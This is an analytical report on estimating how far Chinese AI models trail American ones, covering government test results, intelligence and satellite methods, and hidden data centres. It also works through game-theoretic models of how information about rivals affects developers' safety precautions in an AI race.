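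In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. DeepSeek's own published results made it look about as good as American models only two months old. A developer can choose which results to publish, and a model's training data may include problems that have been public for a while. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the two models scored within three points of each other.

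The pattern recurred in June, when Z.ai described its GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's newest models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. It did better in hacking, where it matched a four-month-old model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, caused more alarm. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a web page. Moonshot's own figures were more modest, with Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

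A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The strongest American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 could be both excellent at designing web pages and mediocre at breaking into computers.

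Testers can underestimate a model too. GLM-5.2's math scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out instructions that Z.ai had supplied. A developer that wanted to look weak could also keep its best model private and release a worse one.

### How many months behind is China?

Two other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks. For scores at intervals of five percentage points, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model reaching each score. The second estimate is UK AISI's, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

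| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 with American models | about 2 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with American models | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | about 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
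| UK AISI | Open with closed models | 4–7 |

Much of the disagreement about how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the choice of tests. Private tests probably deserve more weight, because a developer cannot train for problems it has never seen. On those tests, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were about six to ten months behind the best American ones, with a smaller gap in some subjects.

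Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. UK AISI thinks it has narrowed since the start of 2025, when it was six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Comparing open and closed models is also not quite the same as comparing China and the United States, because American companies publish some models' weights and Chinese companies keep some private.

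Percentages can make a large gap in ability look tiny when the problems are easy. If one model's odds of solving a problem are 14 times another's, on problems that the better model solves 99.9 percent of the time, the weaker one still solves about 98.6 percent. On problems that the better model solves half the time, the weaker one solves about 7 percent. The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October 2026 is therefore compatible with a lag of many months, if the tests were fairly easy.

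Some analysts assess competitiveness rather than test scores. On that basis, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judged China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, though far behind in chips. A cheap model can win customers without being the best, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks.

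### Papers, patents, hiring and procurement

Scientific papers can reveal methods that photographs can't. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Outsiders could check whether those numbers were consistent with the size of the model. But the figures covered only the final training run. The resulting cost, under $6 million, excluded earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips, yet many readers took it for the cost of the whole project.

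Analysts learn the most from such documents by comparing them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with technical papers and supply-chain data. It examined, for instance, whether the Chinese company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

Patents are a weaker guide. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, and several generations of models may appear in that time. Companies also often prefer to keep valuable training methods secret. Patent counts also rise when governments reward companies for filing.

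Job advertisements and purchasing records are more timely. A company that suddenly hires engineers to run very large clusters probably expects to get one, and local officials sometimes announce building milestones. Epoch AI used one such notice to estimate that another building at Horinger would open in December 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that such open sources might work well against developers that are not trying to hide. A developer that is trying to hide can hire through a front company, stop its staff from publishing and rent chips under another name. A lack of publications can be a clue, as it was for Flyorov in 1942, but it is a weaker one in AI because many companies publish little for ordinary commercial reasons.

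### Spies and intercepts

An employee can explain what a model is for and how well it works, which nobody can learn by observing a building from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and ready for use within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that agencies start with people, as they did when searching for secret weapons programmes, and list those likely to do restricted research. Agencies could then check financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and interview researchers and people close to them.

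Human sources can also be wrong or lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball convinced Western agencies that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, which did not exist. An AI researcher may sincerely overrate a project or know only one part of it.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, can pick up executives' messages and equipment orders, but it is less useful for watching a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the enormous amounts of data chips exchange during training stay inside the data centre, and that a developer can disconnect the training network from the internet. An intruder who gets into the data centre can learn far more. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which covers American data centres, describes an attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a top technology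 company.

AI may change the relative value of these methods. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human spies will become more valuable because AI will make technical collection cheap, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps weaken secure electronic communication. It adds that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where those spies will operate.

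In the United States, the CIA recruits foreign sources and the National Security Agency intercepts communications. CAISI is responsible for assessing foreign models and the state of international competition. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Department of Energy and White House offices on intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects.

Less is publicly known about how China monitors rivals' AI. The Ministry of State Security is its main civilian intelligence agency, and the armed forces have their own intelligence and cyber units. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, collects foreign technical literature. None of this shows how well either country's agencies understand what they collect.

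### Internal models and secret methods

A company may keep a model internal for months or permanently. CAISI's figures from July 2026 give some idea of how much this can hide. On CAISI's private programming test, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, scored 80 percent, while Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, scored 61. In exploiting software flaws, they scored 57 and 38. But OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on the programming test, so the best restricted model was barely ahead of the best public one on that test.

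Release delays can distort the apparent gap between countries. Suppose the best public Chinese model is eight months behind the best public American one. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is eleven months. If the delays are reversed, it is five. Testers of public models would report eight months in both cases.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because they don't change how a developer's data centres look. Rivals may notice them only when the developer releases a model that seems too good for the chips it is thought to have. They would then have to work out whether the developer used a better method, smuggled chips or distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Decoder reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

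AI systems that do AI research could widen all these gaps, because a company could speed up without hiring anyone or building new facilities. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research in a February 2026 report, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research considerably before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* adds that the report depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence, but a foreign government normally has only what the company publishes.

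Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figures on its code output to try to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. The amount of code produced is an imperfect measure of progress. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the speed of research unless AI also sped up the rest of the work. A team that can produce code more easily may also try many more ideas that fail.

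A company might have reasons to keep an acceleration in its AI development secret, especially if a few months of it could produce an extremely powerful system. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several obstacles to secrecy. Training might require feedback from large numbers of customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the importance of what they know. These obstacles are argued for rather than measured, and the one about intelligence agencies assumes they already have access to the right company.

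### Hidden data centres

A secret AI project would still need chips. *How to Catch a GPU* considers what would reveal data centres of different sizes if their owners didn't try to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders could see | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of this size | Fairly good |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hotels and hospitals | Poor |
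| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

In one small test, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would help, but only with the power company's cooperation, and smelters and paper mills could be mistaken for data centres because they also use a lot of power around the clock.

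Concealment makes the task harder. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. After analysts have traced all the chips they can, about a million may remain unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. A secret site could stay off the electricity grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

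*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large underwater site could perhaps escape notice completely once it was running. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because few yards can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. The main obstacle to running such a site is maintenance, since large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair.

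How quickly intelligence agencies could find a secret project by combining all these methods is hard to judge from public information. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to put their chips under joint supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country cheating with the other 1.5 percent would have to keep its project hidden for more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

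The reasoning is that progress depends on compute, and a secret project would have far less of it than the open ones. The decade would shrink if the cheat found or stole much better algorithms. The group acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also assumes an agreement with inspections. Without one, governments would have to find the chips on their own.

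### Why rivals exaggerate and conceal

Companies exaggerate to attract customers, investors and staff. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite photographs suggested that it had enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site did later become the world's largest. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

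A Chinese company may also want Washington to think that chip controls have failed. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI, however, estimates that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, will limit Huawei's 2028 output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggles in ten times as much memory as China could supply.

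The same company could have reasons to look weak, since news of a breakthrough might bring tighter controls or encourage American laboratories to speed up. A firm that trained its model on smuggled chips also has a motive to say it used Huawei's, which hides the smuggling and makes Chinese industry look good.

Americans have mixed motives too. A company that wants public money or lighter regulation benefits if officials believe China is close behind, while a company selling its models abroad would like customers to think China is far behind. Officials defending chip controls can cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work, or a narrow one as a reason to tighten them. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win. Its methods offer some protection against bias, because it chose its tests beforehand and reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores. Foreign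 analysts can repeat its public tests on the same downloaded models, but they cannot check its private tests, which provide some of its strongest evidence of a gap.

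## Does knowing a rival's strength make developers take more risks?

Perfect intelligence about a rival's AI would prevent mistakes like the missile gap. It could also show two developers that they are almost level, and each might then drop safety work to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, and found that the danger was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, even its own. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for knowledge that does harm by spreading. Later models confirm that this hazard can arise, but under narrower conditions.

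### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team's capability, *x*, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

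A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Recklessness helps less when µ is larger. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points in capability, and a team that abandons all its precautions gains only one point. If µ is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the most reckless team is likely to win.

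Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs.

**No information.** If nobody knows any team's capability, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*es*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The cost is therefore ε/*n*. Gain and cost are equal when:

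*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions.

**Private information.** Now each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams, suppose each sets its safety at a fixed share, *k*, of its capability, so *s* = *kx*. The stronger team then wins, and a team with capability *x* expects to win with probability *x*/µ. A cut of ε lets it beat rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) stronger than itself, which adds ε/((1 − *k*)µ) to its chance of winning. Multiplying this by the value of winning, *ekx*, and setting it equal to the cost, ε*x*/µ, gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams the result is:

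*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Strong teams take more precautions because they expect to win without cutting them.

**Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. It would then get *s* − Δ from winning, against (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader chooses:

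*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

### Two worked examples

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (*e* = 1) in a race where capability matters a lot (µ = 2). With no information, *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With private information, each team sets *s* at half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2µ/3 = 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability, up to 1. Its average safety over all possible leads is 7/12, so the risk is 5/12.

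Now suppose the teams are less hostile, with *e* = 0.5, but capability matters little, with µ = 0.5. With no information, safety is 0.5. With private information, safety is two-thirds of capability, and the winner's average capability is 1/3, so average safety is 0.22. With public information, the average capability gap between the teams is µ/3, or 1/6, and safety is that gap divided by *e*, which averages 0.33.

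| Risk of disaster | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both examples, but public information is more dangerous than private information only in the first. With enmity at 0.5, this is true only when µ is above about 1.67.

### Why a close race is dangerous when everyone can see it

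Averages hide how differently the two kinds of information work. These are the risks for three particular pairs of teams when *e* = 1 and µ = 2:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

In the first pair, both teams are strong. If each knows only its own strength, each thinks it is probably ahead and takes almost full precautions. If they learn that only 0.1 separates them, the weaker team sees that it could win by being slightly less careful. The leader has to cut its precautions to prevent this, and the weaker team can respond with another cut. The cuts stop only when the leader's safety is down to 0.1, because the weaker team would then have to give up all its safety just to draw level.

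Public information helps in the other two pairs. A leader that can see that its rival is far behind has no reason to hurry. With private information, a team of capability 0.8 knows that it is below average and cuts its precautions because it fears a strong rival, even though its actual rival isn't strong.

Private information leads to great danger only when every team is weak, while public information does so whenever the top two are close in capability. As capability matters more (a larger µ), the chance that two teams are both weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², but the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Public information therefore looks worse in races where capability matters most.

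Enmity and the number of teams can matter more than information. In the first example, halving enmity cuts the risk from 33 to 19 percent with private information and from 42 to 23 percent with public information. Raising the number of teams from two to five, with enmity still at 1, increases the risk to 60 percent with no information and to about 67 percent with private or public information.

### What changes when the better team can lose

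In the Armstrong model the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is minute. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the scores and payoffs but made the winner partly random. For two states, A and B:

*P*(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score))

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 percent when *m* is 5 and 99 percent when *m* is 50. The Armstrong model is the case where *m* is infinite.

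Luck makes a tie less dangerous than in the Armstrong model, where it leads to certain disaster. If two states both know they are equally capable, a cut of ε in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. The gain from the cut, *m*ε*es*/4, equals its cost, ε/2, when each state's safety is *s* = 2/(*me*), again capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, both states take full precautions when *m* is 2, but the risk of disaster is 56 percent when *m* is 5 and 89 percent when *m* is 20.

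Revealing capabilities can therefore increase or reduce risk-taking. States that discover they are close cut their precautions, while states that discover they are far apart compete less, and the weaker one may give up. The first effect dominates when *m* is high, because a small cut in precautions can then decide the race. As *m* falls, close rivals quickly restore their precautions, since cutting them now gives less advantage. States with private information do so more slowly, because a weak state still fears that it is behind and keeps taking risks, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

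Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44. Public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and less dangerous below that. This threshold should not be taken as a general rule, because the simulation began from a near tie. At those values of enmity and µ, the Armstrong formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for both kinds of information. When developers knew no one's capability, including their own, the race remained at least as safe as with private information. This result has little practical use, since a developer can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are.

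Four historical cases illustrate the argument. In the missile race, the Americans wrongly believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own.

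These cases fit the theory only loosely. A Soviet bluff misled Americans in the late 1950s, whereas states in the model never hold false beliefs about how strong a rival is likely to be. In most of the cases, the main danger was a larger arsenal or a war rather than an accident caused by skipping precautions. Four chosen examples also can't show how often the pattern holds.

It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how certain researchers are about the way forward. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. AI developers in 2026 know that more compute usually produces better models, which suggests a high *m*. But a new training method could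 let a weaker developer overtake a stronger one, which suggests a lower *m*.

### When the laggard is the greater danger

In both models, a wider visible gap makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reached a different result by letting rivals wait. In its model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely and win.

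Two states at the second level can be somewhat cautious, because each has a good chance of reaching safety first and can meanwhile compete with a weaker version that it understands well. A state at the first level has only a crude version that it barely understands. If that version has a fair chance of working, a state that badly wants to avoid losing may gamble on deploying it early. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

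*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when a laggard catches up, the danger rises if hostility is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, because it was holding back before. The danger falls if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable. The paper compares this to a footrace. Level runners have little reason to risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may take a short cut.

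Whether a lag of several months leaves Chinese developers hopelessly behind or still capable depends on what they could do with the models they have. Neither a test score alone nor the length of the lag shows that.

In the model, partial safety improvements can also backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always used their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster was below about 17 percent, and neither used it if the chance was above about 20 percent. A discovery that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would make each use safer but could make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using a version they had avoided.

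### Testing the assumptions

A losing developer could also have a serious accident, but in the Armstrong model only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, the risk rose, because each state got less of the benefit of its own care. In the example with *e* = 1, µ = 2 and no information, each state halves its safety if both sides' precautions count equally, and the risk goes from zero to 50 percent.

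Each team also chooses only once, whereas real developers can see what a rival does and respond. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when internal capability is hidden.

Capability is also not fixed. A laboratory that learns it is behind can buy more chips or move staff from safety to training. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely. This supports the earlier finding about the number of competitors. But because firms can shift resources, news of a rival's strength could also change the race in ways that the Armstrong formulas leave out.

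The teams in the model cannot bargain either, so a leader cannot offer a laggard anything for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied whether rivals in future technology races could make deals like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology with countries that agreed not to build weapons. Both sides would need some idea of the gap between them to agree on terms, so a deal might require the same information that is dangerous without one.

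Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes the model more useful to customers, so it is too simple to assume that safety only slows AI developers down. Other work, such as spending two more months testing a finished model, mostly causes delay. If the first precautions cause little or no delay, even close rivals should keep them, and the race would mainly erode those that cause substantial delay. Uncertainty about whether safety research works could lead a cautious state to take fewer precautions, since it would hesitate to give up performance for a benefit it might never get.

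People may also behave differently from the teams in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, players advanced one step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning. In the planned tests, players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

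Further analysis found that players took more risks when they were behind and when their opponent's last choice had been risky. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, while the response to the opponent's choice was more robust. This suggests that information about a rival's precautions may affect developers' risk-taking as much as information about its capability. However, the experiment only loosely resembles AI development, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

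### Which advice survives

Reducing hostility is the best-supported advice, because lower enmity never increases the risk in any of the three main models, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. Sharing the winner's gains would also help, since *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it weakens the incentive to deploy first. Merging teams usually reduces the danger too. The main exception is a race with private information in which capability matters far more than recklessness, because having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

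Keeping capabilities secret helps closely matched, hostile rivals in a decisive race, but it harms rivals who are far apart without knowing it, so secrecy is not sound general advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness in the early stages of a technology and more caution near the end. They also warn against hype, since a government that wrongly believes a race is decisive will cut precautions needlessly. Their example is less convincing now than it was in 2023, when they cited excitement about language models and experts still thought transformative AI was decades away.

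Secrecy can also damage trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In their model, with µ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, private information gives a 33 percent risk of disaster. Public information gives a lower risk if openness reduces enmity to below about 0.76, so a modest gain in trust could outweigh the danger of revealing a close race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

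The effect also depends on whether developers learn how strong a rival's model is or how to build it. Stafford and colleagues warn that if secrets become impossible to keep, lagging developers who had no hope of winning could become capable enough to gamble. A government could therefore reasonably publish test scores while keeping its laboratories' methods secret.

Warnings about dangerous models are a harder case, because they reveal progress as well as danger. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to tell the public. A warning helps others prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, but a competitor may also infer from it that the laboratory is ahead. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

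In Ding's numerical example, advanced laboratories publish 18 percent of their dangerous findings and others publish 28 percent. A competitor speeds up after 61 percent of these public warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem, competitors speed up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report almost a third of their findings. Larger rewards for public warnings can do harm, because past a certain point the extra racing outweighs the extra protection.

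The percentages come from invented inputs, so only the direction of the effects is informative. Ding's model also omits the risk that a foreign government, knowing that confidential reports exist but unable to read them, will imagine something worse than they contain.

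## When does watching a rival make it safe to slow down?

In most of the models above, each rival chooses only once. If rivals can watch and respond to each other, a firm might slow down because it expects its rival to notice and slow down too. Whether it is safe to slow down first depends on how soon the rival would notice and whether it would follow.

### Where two firms stop if each can see the other

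The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would rather slow down if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with such preferences might still race. In their model, two firms advance an AI technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped, because the danger comes from building new systems rather than using old ones.

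Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm racing alone gains by continuing only until the yearly risk of disaster reaches the percentage growth rate of its profit. If two firms are still racing at that point, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. No equilibrium therefore takes the technology past that point. The technology will also get at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started.

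The ceiling can be dangerously high. Suppose each year of a firm's own development raises its profit by 8 percent, and each year of its rival's development lowers it by 4 percent. The yearly risk of disaster starts at 2 percent and grows by 10 percent a year, so it reaches 8 percent after about 14 years. The floor and the ceiling coincide at that point, and both firms stop. By then, there is a 45 percent chance that the disaster has happened.

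If the two firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose an earlier one. When both advance together, each firm's profit grows by only 8 − 4 = 4 percent a year, so they would stop when the risk reached 4 percent, after about seven years. The chance of disaster would be 18 percent. Without that commitment, the risk is higher because each firm ignores the harm its progress does to its rival's profits. Both figures also leave out harm to everyone else.

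### What a delay in detection does

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* models this delay with a detection rate of ω per year, so the average lag is 1/ω years. In the example here, two firms have just passed the ceiling and the yearly risk is constant at λ = 0.10. Each firm's own development still raises its profit at the rate α = 0.08, while its rival's development lowers that profit at β = 0.04. Firms discount future profit at *r* = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, and the values below are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

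| What happens from now on | Formula | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop | 1/*r* | 20 |
| The firm races and its rival stops | 1/(*r* + λ − α) | 14.3 |
| Both firms race | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 9.1 |
| The firm stops and its rival races | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 5.3 |

This is the coordination game described earlier, since each firm does best if both stop and worst if it stops alone. A firm that stops first against a rival that will follow gets something between 5.3 and 20. Until the rival notices, the firm loses ground and the risk of disaster continues. Once the rival notices and stops, the firm has a safe income worth 1/*r*. Weighing the two stages by how long each lasts gives:

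*value of stopping first* = (1 + ω/*r*) ÷ (*r* + λ + β + ω)

A firm would rather stop first than race for ever if this exceeds 1/(*r* + λ − α + β), which simplifies to:

ω > *r*α ÷ (λ − α + β)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.004 ÷ 0.06, or 1/15, so the average lag must be under 15 years. Stopping first is worth 7.5 with a 30-year lag, 12.8 with a five-year lag and 17.6 with a one-year lag.

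A more dangerous technology makes cooperation easier. If the yearly risk were 20 percent, cooperation would be possible with a lag of up to 40 years. This is because a firm that races forever faces the risk forever, while one that stops first faces it only until its rival notices. The 15-year limit is not reassuring, though, because it depends on profits changing slowly, as they do in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, the limit would be 18 months.

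A short enough lag rules out racing for ever, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, because it gains ground until it notices that its rival has stopped. With a lag of one month, stopping second is worth about 0.2 more than stopping first, while each firm loses about 1.2 for every year that both hold out. A firm that held out for much more than two months would therefore lose more than it could gain.

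As the lag shrinks, the gain from stopping second and the delay both shrink. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast, firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω. In this example, their formula limits the expected overshoot to about a year of development if the average lag is a month, and to about two and a half months if it is a week.

### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

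In that example, each firm knew that its rival would stop if it saw the firm stop. Now suppose a firm is only partly confident of this, because its rival might instead be a type that will race forever whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a leader who sincerely thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

Two willing firms can cooperate by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With the numbers above and a ten-year lag, there are three zones of trust:

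- **Below 62 percent confidence**, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **From 62 to 75 percent**, willing firms may stop together, but they may also race for ever, because neither would stop first.
- **Above 75 percent**, stopping first is better than racing for ever, so an endless race between two willing firms becomes less likely. Its probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing.

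Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, but also to cheat on an agreed stopping date by racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. The table shows both effects for a firm that is 60 percent confident in its rival.

| Average lag | Stop together now | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 14.1 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 years | 14.1 | 14.2 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
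| 5 years | 14.1 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| 1 year | 14.1 | 15.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |

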